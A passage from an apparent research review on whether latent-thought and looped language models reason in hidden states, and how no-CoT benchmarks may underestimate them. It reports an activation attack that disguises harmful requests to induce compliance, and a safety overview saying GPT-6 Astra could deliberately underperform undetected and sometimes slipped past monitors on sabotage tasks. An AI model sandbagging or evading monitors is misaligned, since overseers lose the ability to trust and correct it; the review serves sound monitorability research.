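The wrong thoughts hardly lowered Coconut's accuracy, so these models' thoughts contained little that MMLU required. The study is weaker evidence about Coconut in general. Zhang and colleagues trained the models to use latent thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments suggest that thoughts are unnecessary, and then tested them on a very different task. The training may never have required the models to put anything useful in their thoughts.

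Zhang and colleagues also tried to manipulate the thoughts on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They trained a probe to recognize harmful requests from a hidden state $e$. They then looked for the smallest change, of size $\epsilon$ in direction $v$, that brought the probe's estimate $P$ below a threshold $P_0$:

$$\min_{\epsilon, v} |\epsilon| \quad \text{such that} \quad P(e + \epsilon v) \le P_0,\; \|v\| = 1$$

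In effect, this intervention disguises a harmful request as a safe one. When it changed the written reasoning tokens, Llama 3 8B complied with 50% of requests and Llama 2 7B with 58%. When it changed the latent thoughts, they complied with 5% and 0%, respectively. The gap was much smaller for Qwen, at 11.9% for written tokens and 9.6% for latent thoughts. A written chain of thought usually has many more than five tokens, which gives an attacker more places to intervene. Even so, these models' decisions to refuse do not seem to depend much on their latent thoughts.

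They also tested the shortcut explanation by planting cues in the data, either making some answer options correct more often or adding a passage full of material related to the answer. They report that Coconut consistently relied on these cues on both MMLU and HotpotQA, which requires linking several facts. This shows that a model with latent thoughts can learn a shortcut. A model that writes out its reasoning can learn one too, so the result doesn't count against latent thoughts in particular without a matched comparison between the two.

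### The case for steerable steps

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach a much more favourable conclusion. They studied Coconut and CODI on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and describe the thoughts as faithful, steerable encodings of reasoning steps. Their own interventions give only limited support for this:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
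|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards a state that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Transplant all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Removing every thought left nearly nine in ten answers unchanged, and replacing all the thoughts with those from another problem changed only one in forty. Chang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the transplants carry over a "reasoning plan", because 48.3% of them pushed the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of the changed answers, transplanted thoughts moved about 1.2% of all answers towards the other problem's answer,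 and transplanted written reasoning moved 28.5%. If they are percentages of all transplants, 48.3% is close to the 50% expected by chance.

The steering results are evidence that thoughts can influence answers. But a deliberately chosen edit can change an answer even if the model normally ignores that part of its state. On ProsQA, Aswal and colleagues amplified the directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Strong enough amplification changed answers in both Coconut and the placeholder model, even though deleting all the thoughts had made no difference to either model's accuracy.

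Chang and colleagues also used their edits to improve the models. GSM8K scores rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which means the models solved about 5 to 24 more of the 1,319 problems. The gains are unlikely to be pure luck because they appeared with every method and model tried, but they are too small to be much evidence of how the models reason.

### Can written reasoning be recovered?

Decoding gives the results most favorable to the original claim. Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each thought through the readout and kept the ten most likely tokens. They then searched these tokens for the known solution, working backwards from the end and checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared before its result.

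One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut's thoughts, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, separated by formatting marks. These are the written solution's three results, in order.

On GSM8K, a search of the models' continuous thoughts found a complete valid solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it was not able to find just any solution. When numbers copied from the question were excluded, Coconut on GPT-2 still reached 65%, but the other three models fell to between 8% and 17% because they mostly encoded the results of steps, not the numbers that went into them.

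Dilgren and Wiegreffe then developed a method that doesn't need the solution in advance. It generates a possible calculation for each decoded number, changes one of the inputs in the question and checks whether the decoded number changes as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method recovered a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The recovery rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers.

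This shows that the decoded numbers respond to the question in the right way but, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out, not that the final answer depends on them. They cite stronger evidence from Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who studied CODI on Llama-3.2-1B with three-step problems. The third and fifth thoughts stored the first two intermediate results, and replacing hidden states confirmed that the model needed those results.

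Controls run by Aswal and colleagues show why decoding needs this kind of support. On GPT-2, intermediate results appeared more often in the placeholder model than in CODI, even though the placeholder model has no feedback. They also appeared in a model trained only on written reasoning, once it was given blank positions. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely for later steps.

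The evidence that Coconut performs a search on ProsQA has a similar problem. The probability of the nodes that lead to the target rises from thought to thought, but Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern with placeholders instead of continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the node Hao and colleagues saw gaining probability was the model's final answer, which fits a record of the answer better than a search still in progress.

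Chang and colleagues used a different decoder, a learned linear map from latent thoughts to the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. The map's outputs matched those states well, but they are hidden states rather than readable text. When they passed the thoughts through the readout, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

### A value one can read but not usefully change

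Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, give an unusually clear example of the difference between decodable and used information. They trained a three-layer version of CODI on short calculations in which numbers wrap around at 50, so that 55 becomes 5. Given three inputs, the model has to compute

$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}$$
$$s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

and answer with $s_3$. Suppose the inputs are 6, 9 and 4. The intermediate value is $6 \times 9 + 1 = 55$, which becomes 5, and the answer is $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$.

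The intermediate value is readable in all six latent thoughts. The readout gave it an average probability of between 36% and 71% in each thought, taken over layers and test problems. Someone who only decoded the thoughts might conclude that the model uses this number in all six.

To find out, one needs a second problem that differs only in the middle input, such as 6, 7 and 4. Its intermediate value is 43 and its answer is 23. The researcher runs this problem, replaces the hidden state at one position with the state from the first problem, and checks whether the answer becomes 21. Liang and Pan ran this kind of test on many pairs of problems:

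| Position of the replaced state | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens latent mode | up to 100% |
| Thought 1 | about 80% |
| Thought 2 | up to about 70% |
| Thoughts 3 to 6 | 0% |

At thought 5, for example, the researcher can find the value 43 and replace it with 5, and the model's answer is still 23.

The model may still use the later thoughts. In another test, Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from attending to any of the thoughts or their markers, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. They then restored access to one position at a time. Access to any one of thoughts 1 to 4 restored most of the accuracy, but access to a marker did not. So thoughts 3 and 4 can supply the value, but replacing only one of them has no effect, probably because the old value is still available in the others. Thoughts 5 and 6 seem to be spare copies.

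Because this model holds several copies of the same information, changing one thought without affecting the answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use that information. The researcher should also replace all the copies together. Decoding the information from a thought is even weaker evidence that the model does use it, since decoding works equally well here on copies the model uses and copies it doesn't.

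A trained probe could already detect the intermediate value at the opening marker after the second layer, before the model had fed back any thoughts. The last input, $x_3$, went directly from the question to the answer position, where the model combined it with $s_2$. Neither multiplication seems to have required the feedback loop, and the thoughts seem mainly to have carried a finished result to the answer position.

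### Longer problems do not produce longer chains

If each thought performed a step, problems with more steps should fill more of the thoughts with different results. Liang and Pan tested this on problems with up to 31 consecutive calculations. With three calculations, both intermediate values could be read from the thoughts. With four or more, only the last one or two could be read, and giving the model as many as 20 thoughts on the longest problems did not change this.

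The model could still answer many long problems because their answers tend to depend on the last few inputs and very little on the rest. Results wrap around at 50, so multiplication often erases information about earlier results. For example, $3 \times 10$ and $8 \times 10$ both give 30, so after a multiplication by 10 it no longer matters whether the earlier result was 3 or 8. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 lose information in this way.

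When the arithmetic was modulo a prime such as 41, no multiplication lost information, so every earlier input mattered. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could directly control how much information each step erased. This small model apparently could not learn to carry a long calculation through its thoughts when no shorter method existed.

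Li and colleagues looked for a chain in a different way. They set thought $t$ to zero, stopped the model at a later thought $s$, and measured how much its prediction of the answer had changed:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{normal}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{t \text{ zeroed}}\big)\right]$$

In written reasoning, a step mostly influenced the next one. In latent reasoning, the influence often skipped several thoughts, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early thought straight to the last. Every thought can attend to all the earlier ones, which makes these skips easy. The skips suggest that six thoughts often form a shorter chain than six written steps would, with several thoughts drawing on the same early result.

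### Why the studies disagree

The largest differences come from the task. With the same base model and training method, removing all of Coconut's thoughts doesn't reduce its accuracy on ProsQA, but it eliminates most of its accuracy on GSM8K. Aswal and colleagues also found that on ProsQA, GPT-2's thoughts barely change from one to the next, so copying the previous thought predicts the next one as well as any fitted rule. On GSM8K, the thoughts of Coconut and CODI do change.

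The effect of swapping thoughts also depends on training. Swapping had almost no effect in models that learned latent reasoning on easy puzzles and were then tested on other tasks.

The base model makes a difference that accuracy alone would not reveal. Aswal and colleagues gave the model one problem, inserted hidden states from another, and measured how far this restored the model's normal output for the other problem:

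$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On GSM8K, inserting all six thoughts worked well for both Coconut and CODI on GPT-2. On Llama, it still worked for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut, even though deleting Coconut's thoughts cut accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. Llama's Coconut thoughts also barely changed from one to the next. The simplest explanation is that this model needs the extra positions but stores little problem-specific information in them.

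Larger models may depend less on continuous thoughts because they can do more in a single forward pass. This would fit the lower flip rates that Li and colleagues found in stronger models, and the 10.7% that Chang and colleagues found after removing every thought. No study has varied model size while holding the data and training fixed, so this remains a guess.

Chang et al. and Zhang et al. disagree mostly about interpretation. Both found that a model usually keeps its answer when it receives thoughts from another problem. The claim that the thoughts are faithful reasoning steps is based mainly on decoding and steering, and neither can establish what the model normally uses.

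### What six latent thoughts establish

Six latent thoughts set an upper limit of six feedback steps. They are not a finding that the model took six reasoning steps.

A model may carry out more or fewer reasoning steps than it has continuous thoughts. A forward pass has many layers and may complete more than one operation. For example, Liang and Pan's small model seems to have completed its first multiplication before any feedback. But several thoughts may hold copies of one result or nothing the model needs. On ProsQA, the models gave nearly all their answers without using feedback. In CODI on three-step arithmetic, there is causal evidence for two needed intermediate results across six thoughts.

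Even those two results may not form a chain, because the 30 and the 40 in Carmen's problem don't depend on each other and a model could compute both in the same pass. To demonstrate two dependent feedback steps, a researcher would have to change the result in one thought and show that the next result changes to the value that follows from it, and that the answer changes to match. The same test should fail when placeholders replace the fed-back states.

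## Why can benchmarks designed for fixed-depth transformers underestimate these models?

An ordinary transformer does the same amount of serial computation before every token, so a test that requires an immediate answer gives it a single score. A looped model's score can change with the number of loops, and a continuous-thought model's score can change with the number of thoughts, but most existing tests don't account for this.

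The usual yardstick is a mathematics test that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, published in December 2025. He gave language models competition problems and required an immediate answer, with no chain of thought. A language model estimated how long each problem would take a person. Greenblatt then calculated a 50% time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model should complete half the time. A typical fit is

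$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{a}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $a$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months. Both results depend on estimates of how long humans take. If every estimate were double the true time, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the estimates for hard problems were too long, the doubling time would also be wrong.

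The time people spend on a problem doesn't convert into a number of reasoning steps either. A person might spend three minutes on ten small sums that a transformer can do in parallel, or on recalling a theorem that the model retrieves at once.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Greenblatt also found that recent models do better when the prompt repeats the question or adds meaningless filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

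Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on nested arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. Some of the results were:

| Model | Arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
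| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

No single filler works in every setting. On multiplication, the fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that fillers raised scores on multiple-choice exams by up to 12.4 points, but more than 64 copies of a padding token sharply lowered most models' scores.

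Filler tokens give an ordinary transformer more positions to work in without lengthening its longest serial path. Brauer and colleagues observed this in DeepSeek V3, which solved 31% of small systems of equations without filler and up to 61% with it. In both cases the intermediate values formed one after another through the layers, in the same order, but filler spread them over the filler positions instead of keeping them at the answer position. Replacing the cached states at the filler positions with states from another problem changed 35% of the answers, so the model was using what was stored there.

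The gain from filler can also have other causes. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' tests, filler helped even when its positions could not attend to the question, so the model could not have been working on the problem at those positions.

Filler tokens could have a larger effect in designs where each extra token lengthens the hidden path, such as a looped model with shared cache slots, but neither group tested such a design.

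### A single loop count can hide longer chains

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a default setting can hide ability. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained small models from scratch to follow chains of made-up facts, a recipe that Lam-Muir and Massoli and colleagues reused for their probes. Each fact is one hop. For example, "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" would be a two-hop question, with John Lennon as the unwritten intermediate result.

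Their first experiment used only two-hop questions. The models learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, but 5% of those facts never appeared in a two-hop training question. The test questions combined facts from that 5%. A four-layer model that ran once never learned to answer them. The same design succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the training data when it ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times.

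An ordinary eight-layer model also failed, although it had the same depth as the four-layer model with two iterations. It could find the intermediate entity, but only in its last layers, too late to look up the second fact. In a looped model, the layers that retrieve the first fact run again and can retrieve the second.

The second experiment varied the number of hops, using 2,000 facts and up to 15,000 training questions for each number of hops. Training started with single facts and two-hop questions, and added a hop whenever accuracy passed 95%. Kohli and colleagues trained separate models with fixed loop counts from one to eight, plus one whose loop count varied between two and eight.

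The model trained with six iterations learned to answer questions of up to 13 hops, and the one trained with eight learned up to 16. All the models struggled with longer questions when run with the same number of iterations as in training. With more iterations and the same weights, the six-iteration model reached 17 hops and the eight-iteration model reached 24. Testing the eight-iteration model only at its default setting would therefore have missed a third of its range. Models trained with four or fewer iterations did not improve in this way.

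The two models differed partly because the eight-iteration model had seen longer questions in training. When Kohli and colleagues trained every model on questions of up to 12 hops, the six-iteration model reached 14 hops, while the eight-iteration and variable models both reached 19.

They also trained ordinary models with 8, 16 and 24 layers, matching the depth of the four-layer looped model at two, four and six iterations. An ordinary four-layer model learned only two or three hops. The deeper ordinary models learned more, but fewer than the looped models of equal depth. None could answer questions longer than those it had learned in training.

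The size of the gain varies between training runs. With a standard weight initialization, one of five runs of a five-iteration model gained nothing from extra iterations, and three eventually got worse with more iterations. So the best loop count may lie between the default and the maximum, and a tester has to try several.

A rule that stops the loop automatically can also lower the score. Kohli and colleagues tried the rule that Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn, which stops when the prediction barely changes, and found that it often stopped too early. Their own rule also requires the prediction to be confident:

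$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) < 0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad H(p_t) < 3$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction after iteration $t$, and $H$ is its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The added condition let the loop continue when the prediction was temporarily stable but the model was uncertain.

This is direct evidence that testing a model at its default loop count can underestimate its ability, but it comes only from small models trained for one task. Huginn showed no sign of the same effect on GSM8K without CoT, where its accuracy stayed near 5% from 8 to 256 iterations.

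### Problems that are too short

A test whose problems all need only a few steps can't measure how much additional steps help. Cheng and Zhang (2026) demonstrate this with latent feedback in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, using recurrent models that work like Coconut. They did not test a looped transformer.

The task is an extended version of ProsQA, in which the model follows links listed in the prompt to one of two candidates. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer model on 400,000 problems with three to six hops, then tested them on problems with seven to 12. The versions differed in what happened between question and answer:

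- **Direct:** nothing
- **Written reasoning:** the steps of the shortest route
- **Pause tokens:** six identical learned tokens
- **Full latent:** six latent thoughts, with the question still available when the model answers
- **Bottleneck latent:** six latent thoughts, which are all that the model can use when it answers

On three to six hops, both latent models were almost perfect and the pause-token model was nearly as good. On seven to 12 hops, the latent models clearly did best and the model with written reasoning did worst. A benchmark that stopped at six hops would have missed most of the difference between pause tokens and latent thoughts.

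Depth alone doesn't explain the latent models' lead on long problems, because Cheng and Zhang generated the longer graphs with a different procedure. The three non-latent models had partly relied on how many links led into or out of certain nodes. Changes in those cues could have lowered their scores even if the number of hops had stayed the same.

Interventions on the bottleneck model give better evidence of hidden steps. Cheng and Zhang paired problems that differed only in where two links led, and moved one latent thought from one problem to the other. Replacing an early thought could switch the answer when the links were close to the starting point, but only replacing a later thought did so when they were further along the route. This is what one would expect from a search that moves outward from the start. Since six thoughts were enough for up to 12 hops, some thoughts must have covered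 more than one hop.

A benchmark can underestimate a model when its hardest problems are too easy for that model. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks without CoT. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them, including a look-up task with up to ten hops.

The researchers based their main estimate on the 31 sets with short answers. The usual curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but Astra had so many perfect scores that there was little data to constrain the fit. Adding ten hypothetical sets of much longer tasks, on which they assumed Astra would score zero, lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes. Their rough judgement is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has disclosed little about Astra's design, so the improvement can't be attributed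 to looping.

### Missing facts or missing steps?

A model can fail a question with several steps because it doesn't know one of the facts. Looped models have less room to store facts than ordinary models of the same depth, so a low score on a test that relies on general knowledge may reflect missing facts rather than shallow reasoning.

One solution is to put the facts in the prompt. Redwood Research gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with every fact it needed, and repeated the question and the tables in the prompt. The model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. The task becomes a series of look-ups in the text, so the remaining errors are not due to missing knowledge.

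Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states when it fails. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it gave a wrong answer after filler tokens, both numbers were usually readable in its hidden states but their sum was not, so the model had usually retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer model had a different problem. It had stored both facts, but the layers that could retrieve the second had already run by the time it was needed. Asking about each fact separately would have shown that both were stored, but would not have revealed this limitation.

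Using made-up facts ensures that a model hasn't memorized the answer, but it can also make a test unrepresentative. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models such as GPT-4o made-up facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. According to Kohli and colleagues' summary, the models succeeded only if both facts had appeared in the same training document or prompt, or if one was a real fact from pre-training. A test that used only made-up facts learned separately would have shown no ability to combine them.

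All of this evidence comes from ordinary transformers, apart from the looped models that Kohli and colleagues trained. Missing facts could plausibly lower a large looped model's scores, but these experiments don't test whether they do.

### Tokens, prompts and training

Researchers often measure how much reasoning a model does by counting the tokens it generates. This doesn't work for a looped model such as Huginn, which by design generates a single token whether it runs 4 iterations or 64.

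Token counts can also overestimate how much a model reasons. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) describes a small Qwen3 model that wrote a long digression without getting closer to the answer.

A related mistake is to turn off latent thoughts because reasoning isn't allowed on the test. On GSM8K, this reduced the accuracy of Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 version of Coconut by more than three quarters. The model wrote no reasoning either way, so both results could be reported as a "no-CoT score", but only the one with latent thoughts measures what the deployed model can do in its hidden states.

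Prompts can also change scores substantially. With some fillers made of ordinary words, Qwen3.5-397B stopped giving short answers, and its multiplication score fell from about 90% to nearly zero. Baherwani and colleagues link the drop to the change in format. Astra's testers told the model to answer in "immediate-recall mode", and they say this helped. They did not use that prompt for earlier models, so it may explain some of Astra's lead.

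Even a good prompt may not be enough if the model has had little practice answering without CoT. Kohli and colleagues found that an ability can appear late in training. Their variable-loop model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master four hops, but then learned up to 19 hops with few additional steps. If tested shortly before it mastered four hops, the model would have seemed barely able to link facts.

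We don't know whether Huginn has a similar unused capacity, because Lu and colleagues suppressed its written reasoning with a prompt and did not retrain it to answer directly. Training doesn't always help. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to use filler, with both worked examples and reinforcement learning, and neither produced a benefit that lasted when they tested it.

### Scores that are too high

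The opposite errors are just as common, and some of the remedies for low scores make them more likely.

Models may have memorized answers to published competition problems from their training data, and *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* found that models can be surprisingly good at guessing solutions to such problems. Newly generated problems with many possible answers reduce both risks.

In an earlier version of their experiment, Kohli and colleagues found that models trained on up to 40 hops did well on 80. They then replaced the hidden states in a 60-hop question one position at a time and found that only the last few relations mattered much, because the answer could usually be predicted from them alone. To remove this shortcut, they rebuilt the data so that no relation linked two entities to the same one. No information is then lost along the way, so a model has to use the whole chain.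 The 24-hop result comes from this stricter version.

Cheng and Zhang had also tried to remove superficial cues from their problems, but three of their five models still used some. The researchers discovered this only by changing the links around certain nodes while keeping the correct answer the same.

**Parallel solutions.** A problem may require many operations but few sequential steps, because some operations can run in parallel. In the atomic-number question, a model can retrieve both numbers at once and then add them. Long chains can also have shortcuts. If each iteration of a loop joins pairs of jumps, doubling their length, the model can cover 64 hops in six iterations.

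Training a model before testing it can teach it the skill being tested. Kohli and colleagues trained a model that had learned up to 20 hops on 21-hop questions. Within 50 steps, it answered more than 90% of new 21-hop questions correctly. The training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. A tester can reduce this ambiguity by training the model to answer directly on short problems and testing it only on longer ones. The model may still learn a general method from the short problems, so the tester should report how much training it needed.

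Baherwani and colleagues measured the largest gain from filler in Claude Opus 4.6, whose arithmetic score rose from 61.7% to 91.7%. But they could not insert the filler directly through its interface, and they warn that this may have biased which answers they could count.

### A test graded by steps and iterations

A better test would vary the number of dependent steps and the loop count independently. Suppose each prompt gives new random tables for three rules, red, blue and green. Each rule maps each of 50 symbols to a different symbol. A four-step question might be "Start at K and apply red, green, green, blue." The model must reply with one symbol.

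The prompt contains all the facts, so the model doesn't need to remember any. Every rule maps different symbols to different symbols, so the last few steps are not enough to predict the answer. Guessing is right only 2% of the time. Short questions include extra instructions to stay at the current symbol, so all prompts are the same length.

The table below shows what accuracy might look like for a looped model that runs 16 iterations by default. **All numbers in the table are invented.**

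| Dependent steps | 4 iterations | 8 iterations | 16 iterations | 32 iterations | 64 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 84% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 86% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| 8 | 5% | 24% | 83% | 91% | 86% |
| 12 | 3% | 9% | 41% | 82% | 73% |
| 16 | 2% | 4% | 13% | 47% | 44% |
| 24 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 10% |

To find the longest solvable chain, one first sets a threshold, say 80%. In each column, one then reads down until accuracy falls below it. If $A(j, r)$ is the accuracy on $j$ steps with $r$ iterations, the longest solvable chain is

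$$K(r) = \max\{k : A(j, r) \ge 0.8 \text{ for every tested } j \le k\}$$

This gives 2, 4, 8, 12 and 8 steps for the five loop counts. The model's best result is 12 steps at 32 iterations, but a test at the default would have shown only 8. A benchmark of one- and two-step problems would have shown almost no difference between 8 and 64 iterations.

The result depends on the threshold. At 40%, the longest solvable chain would be 16 steps. An overseer might prefer this lower threshold if the model could make many attempts at a dangerous task.

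The measured limit also depends on the number of problems. With 400 problems per cell, the 82% accuracy at 12 steps has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true accuracy could be below the threshold. With 2,000 problems, the margin is under 2 points. The test also skips from 12 steps to 16, so the model might be able to solve problems with 13, 14 or 15 steps.

The one-step row helps separate small mistakes from a limit on depth. If the model got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve $0.99^{16} \approx 85\%$ of 16-step problems. At 32 iterations it solves 47%, so accumulated small mistakes don't explain the fall in accuracy.

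Between 4 and 16 iterations, the longest chain the model can solve doubles each time the number of iterations doubles, as we would expect if it worked through the chain at about two iterations per step. A model that combined rules in pairs would need only a small, fixed number of extra iterations each time the chain doubled in length. The rules in this test can be combined this way, so solving 12 steps doesn't by itself prove that the model performed 12 operations in sequence.

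In a control task, the model could do 12 separate look-ups and then count how many results fall in the first half of the alphabet. This takes more look-ups than a short chain, but the model can do them all at once. If it does well on the control and badly on 12-step chains, the difficulty is probably having to do the steps in sequence. If it fails both, it may have trouble with that many look-ups.

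The same table works for a continuous-thought model, with the number of latent thoughts in place of the loop count. An ordinary transformer needs only one column, though the tester can add columns for different amounts of filler.

### Equal parameters, equal compute and equal depth

If a looped model solves longer chains than an ordinary one, the reason may be that it does more computation, does that computation in sequence, or reuses the same weights. Separating these explanations requires three comparisons.

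The table lists three ordinary models to compare with a looped model whose four layers run eight times. Width, parameters and compute per token are relative to the ordinary four-layer model, and the figures exclude embeddings and the compute used to attend to a long text.

| Model | Layers stored | Width | Parameters | Compute | Unrolled depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 32 |
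| Ordinary, equal parameters | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary, equal compute | 4 | 2.8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Ordinary, equal depth | 32 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

The equal-parameter comparison measures what the extra iterations add to a model of a given size, but it combines the effects of compute and depth. The equal-compute model uses the same amount of compute on wider layers. If the looped model solves longer chains than this one, more compute alone can't be the reason. But the wide model has eight times as many parameters and is better at storing facts, so the test should supply the facts it needs in the prompt.

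The equal-depth model can do as many operations in sequence as the looped model, but with different weights in every layer. If it matches the looped model, depth probably explains the looped model's advantage. If the looped model still does better, the repeated weights are probably helping it learn a method that works at any length.

Cheng and Zhang's experiment includes two of these comparisons. All five models have about the same number of parameters, and the pause-token model does nearly as much computation as the latent models. But the latent models' six thoughts and answer pass form a path of 28 layers, compared with four for the pause-token model. An ordinary 28-layer model would have shown whether the feedback itself mattered or only the depth it added.

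Kohli and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of layers in sequence, and the looped models learned to follow more hops. Two models can therefore have the same opaque serial depth but differ widely in how long a chain they can follow without writing anything.

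## What should be measured and reported before such a model is deployed?

Comparisons of this kind require details of a model's design and settings, which most frontier developers keep secret. The most prominent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, two days after a news report that it uses a looped architecture.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The report came from The Information, a technology news outlet. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) writes that OpenAI loops only part of the model and that its researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, reviewed the evidence shortly after the release and thought the report was probably right, but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed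 it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said publicly that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but his statement doesn't mention looping. As Raschka points out, a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description. GPT-4's layer count is also secret. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* uses 120 layers as an illustrative guess. On that guess, Astra could run 60 to 240 layers per token, and 240 could mean 240 distinct layers, 120 layers run twice or 60 run four times. The statement therefore rules out a very deep model, but it doesn't reveal how many loops Astra uses or whether OpenAI trained it with more.

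OpenAI has been more open about the results of its monitoring tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests.

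The overview gives no cause for the decline and doesn't mention architecture, and neither does the section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Looping is one possible cause, since a model that does more work before each token may need to write less. But a more capable model may write less because it makes fewer false starts. Raschka associates most of the decline with shorter, less informative chains of thought, and compares Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that needs 80% more tokens for similar performance. He doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer tokens. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate these explanations, because the two models probably differ in much more than architecture.

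Pachocki also said in his statement that CoT monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture changes. He went further three days after the release, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave a fuller account. The researchers studied two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without CoT, and how well it can control its CoT. They found that better text prediction after pre-training and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without CoT, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over CoT. They expect both trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

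This makes architecture a plausible contributor to Astra's decline, but it doesn't establish that looping caused it. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. According to Inc. Russia's report on the study, models with more control over their CoT were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. The findings are compatible with Pachocki's earlier statement, since monitorability could be falling for other reasons even if some architectural changes add to the problem.

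### Does looping matter if depth stays the same?

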